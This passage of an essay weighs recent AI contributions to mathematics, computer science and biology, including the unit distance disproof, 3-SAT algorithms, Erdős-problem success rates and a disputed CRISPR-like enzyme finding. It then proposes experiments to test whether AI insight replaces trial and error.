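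The explanation came after the discovery. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) credits one mathematician with an infinite family of counterexamples the next day and another with a geometric explanation within four days. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Any of the three factors of (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be the linear one, so three different pairs give the same cubic, which is why three points can land in the same place. The difficult part is restricting the pairs so that they form something equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why this works.

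Mathew told Fortune that people could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). BASF's chemists also had a working catalyst before anyone could explain it in detail. But Fable may have had an explanation even though the announcement didn't include one, since people often leave out the reasoning that led them to a formula.

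### Unit distances and the price of a hint

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He found a grid that gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, with no training specifically for mathematics and no program for searching through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

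Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked the proof and wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", though people later worked with an AI tool to improve the presentation. The model could still have tried many ideas within that one shot. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, saw in its written reasoning that it went quickly through a vast array of ideas from across mathematics, then slowed down when it reached the crucial one and worked out the proof methodically. The model seems to have found the idea by trial and error and turned it into a proof by something much more like planning.

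Erdős's grid treats each point as a number in a particular number system. Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains that a natural generalisation, choosing another system and letting the points spread out, gives about the same bound whichever system one chooses. The model instead limited how far the points spread and used a series of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of doing this, but he found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, whereas the model kept going.

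The proof relies on earlier human results about number systems that go back to the 1960s, and Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". But mathematicians also build on old results, and nobody had combined these to solve this problem.

Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal, offers a way to compare insight with persistence. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints contain $k$ bits of information, an expert without them could try all $2^k$ possibilities, so the difficulty is something like

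$$2^k + t$$

where $t$ is the time needed to complete the proof with the hints. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, because the alternative is to look for a proof. (It was worth more than one bit here, since nearly everyone believed the conjecture.) "Generalise the best known construction" is another short hint. Gowers guesses that the full set for this proof would be fairly short.

The formula shows when persistent search can replace insight. Ten bits of hints allow 1,024 possibilities, which a machine that knows the literature might be able to work through without tiring. Thirty bits allow about a billion, so a proof that needs several surprising ideas would be much harder to find by persistence alone. Gowers doesn't expect AI to be limited to proofs that need only a few hints, because he sees no obvious sign that it searches less efficiently than people do.

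Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same experts could have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had assembled them to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. The model's achievement therefore lay partly in searching for a counterexample at all, though Tsimerman warns that a completed proof always looks more obvious than it was.

### An algorithm that nobody steered

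In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how much a clever method can speed up a search. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false or C is true" and has to find values that satisfy all of them. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ combinations to try. Good methods need fewer steps, but under the hypothesis the number must still grow exponentially with $n$ in the worst case.

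The new algorithms take $2^{o(n)}$ steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. For example, a method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would qualify. With 100 variables, it would take 1,024 steps, while trying every combination would take about 10³⁰. Computer scientists had based many other results on the belief that no $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm existed.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. This is a stronger claim than anyone has made about the Jacobian counterexample, because it rules out hints from a mathematician. But it doesn't rule out a large number of failed runs, and the model had learned from people what 3-SAT is and how they had tried to solve it. Luck is a less convincing explanation when two companies' models refute the same hypothesis in the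 same month, unless both made a very large number of attempts.

The result was also unusually easy to trust. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof in the language Lean, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

### Counting the failures

If a model solves about four of every thousand open problems it tries, and its developer announces only those four, the model will look far more capable than it is. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom complain that companies rarely disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. They therefore chose 68 difficult Erdős problems in advance and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with no human guidance and a limit of $300 per problem. Google DeepMind had earlier run an agent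 on every Erdős problem that had a formal statement in a public library. Rybin estimated the success rate of GPT-5.5 Pro on minor open problems, and puts the cost of the unit distance solution at under $100.

| System | Problems attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's agent | 353 Erdős problems | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 difficult Erdős problems | 2 |
| Each of four other systems | The same 68 | 0 |
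| GPT-5.5 Pro (Rybin's estimate) | Minor open problems, one try each | 0.4% |

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine successes were formal statements from seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously settled only four of the seven. But their own test probably understates what the systems can do, because it required proofs in Lean, and a model could find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

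These rates show that companies get results partly by trying many problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, contrasts this with people, who usually choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply. The rates don't show that the models were guessing blindly. Solving two of 68 problems that specialists had failed to solve is impressive, and random typing would not produce a valid proof.

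In a project that Anthropic has described in unusual detail, Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, AI agents that each handled part of the work. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and went much deeper into the mathematics. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound related to it. The subagents achieved more by following their ideas through than the model had by quickly trying 650. But one project can't prove much, and the earlier failures may have helped the second attempt.

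### When checking is slow

A computer can check a proof in minutes or hours. Biology and business rarely allow this, and AI's record there is much less clear.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. If every agent worked the whole time, they spent nearly 20,000 hours searching in total. But the agents searched DNA that people had spent years collecting and sequencing. By early October nobody knew what the enzymes did, and finding out takes laboratory work, as Kelly would have predicted.

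The discovery may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse anyone of deliberate copying, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. The dispute matters here because a search is much easier when it starts from a good tip rather than a database. A full record of the instructions the agents received would help settle it.

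A team of 950 agents divided up a search, which is useful, but that doesn't make it a culture in Henrich's sense. Nobody has shown that the agents built up techniques over generations.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from LLMs (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). The help made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks. Very few people in either group completed the set, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Newer models have overtaken the mid-2025 ones it used, but those already did well on written biology tests, so the result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that some knowledge is hard to get from text. The trial provides little evidence about what an AI could do with its own robotic equipment, because beginners did the laboratory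 work.

Even in software, where computers can test programs quickly, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

A gap like this can arise because writing code is only part of producing a release. Suppose that a release takes ten weeks, with three and a half spent writing code and the rest spent deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it with customers. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes one and a quarter weeks, and the whole release takes seven and three-quarters. The company can then make about 29 per cent more releases in the same time. This calculation does not depend on how intelligent the AI is at coding. AI could also speed up the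 other six and a half weeks, but only if customers respond faster and managers let it make decisions. The gap may also exist because some of the extra code was worthless.

### What each side can claim

None of the systems that produced the mathematics had a body. This is strong evidence against the claim that difficult reasoning needs one, and it fits Chalmers's suggestion that a being without senses could think. Defenders of grounding can answer that the systems got their grounding second-hand, and that mathematics depends less on the senses than almost any other subject. They would find it harder to explain away a machine without senses that designed a better physical object, such as a hinge.

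People who think invention is trial and error can point to AlphaEvolve, the 650 failed ideas and the problems that models failed to solve. But better LLMs needed fewer trials, and a long proof works only if every step is valid. A tinkerer can't sell half a proof the way a bow-maker can sell a mediocre bow. Those who emphasise culture can point out that people supplied the questions, the literature and the checking software. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg in July 2026 that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions of their own.

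The unit distance result also fits poorly with Pinker's expectation that AI would bring better gadgets. OpenAI's model was a general-purpose system, not a tool built for geometry, and it drew on a distant branch of mathematics without anyone telling it to.

LeCun still denies that current LLMs are intelligent. In 2026 he argued that intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skill. He quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports the remark. LeCun's view of intelligence is close to what Byrnes means by general intelligence.

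The unit distance result counts in the model's favour on the Piaget test, because the model found an answer that nobody knew. The model passes if "without prior training" means no training on that particular problem. LeCun can object that it had a great deal of prior training in number theory, but if the test rules out all relevant training, human number theorists fail it too. His point is better as a complaint about how much LLMs need to read before they can do anything new. Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead Google's Gemini programme, made a narrower criticism in the same article, saying that models still lacked the ability to learn from experience.

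These results give both sides only limited evidence about brain-like AGI. If Byrnes is right that the brain's learning algorithm is different from an LLM's, an LLM's success doesn't show that the brain's algorithm is simple or that engineers can find it, and an LLM's failure doesn't show that the brain's algorithm would fail on a chip. But the results do refute the claim that no computer could make an original contribution to mathematics, because one success with any algorithm is enough to do that.

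### Tests that would separate the positions

The most useful test would be in a field where experiments are slow, such as plant breeding or the ageing of batteries. Researchers could give an AI and a team of experts the same records, let each choose 20 experiments, and pick another 20 at random from the feasible options. If the AI reached a given result in five experiments and the experts needed 15, its understanding would be replacing trials, and the delay Kelly describes would shrink. If neither did better than chance, the sceptics would be right about that field. The researchers would have to commit in advance to publishing the result, so that failures counted.

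After the unit distance result, four mathematicians including Thomas Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. This suggests a test of whether a model understands its own proof, since a model that did should be able to extend its techniques in the same way without being told which problem to try. If it could only start another broad search, that would suggest it relies more on wide knowledge and trial and error than on understanding.

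Developers could test how much an AI depends on recent human ideas by training it only on text from before a certain date, then asking it about a later discovery. A model trained only on text from before 1905 would suit Aaronson's Einstein example. The developers would need to exclude all later text, and too little text from that period might survive to train a strong model.

Removing all human text would be a stricter test of the claim about culture. Researchers could put learning agents in a simulated world with materials to build from, and regularly replace the oldest agents with new ones that could learn only from the others. They would also give one agent as much practice as the whole group had, a comparison missing from the wheel experiment in Lille. If only the group developed complicated tools, Henrich would have good evidence that the group does something a single mind can't. If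 the lone agent did just as well, individual learning would look more important. Byrnes expects a society of brain-like AGIs to invent language and technology from scratch, so a supposedly brain-like algorithm that made no progress toward either in such a world would probably lack something people have.
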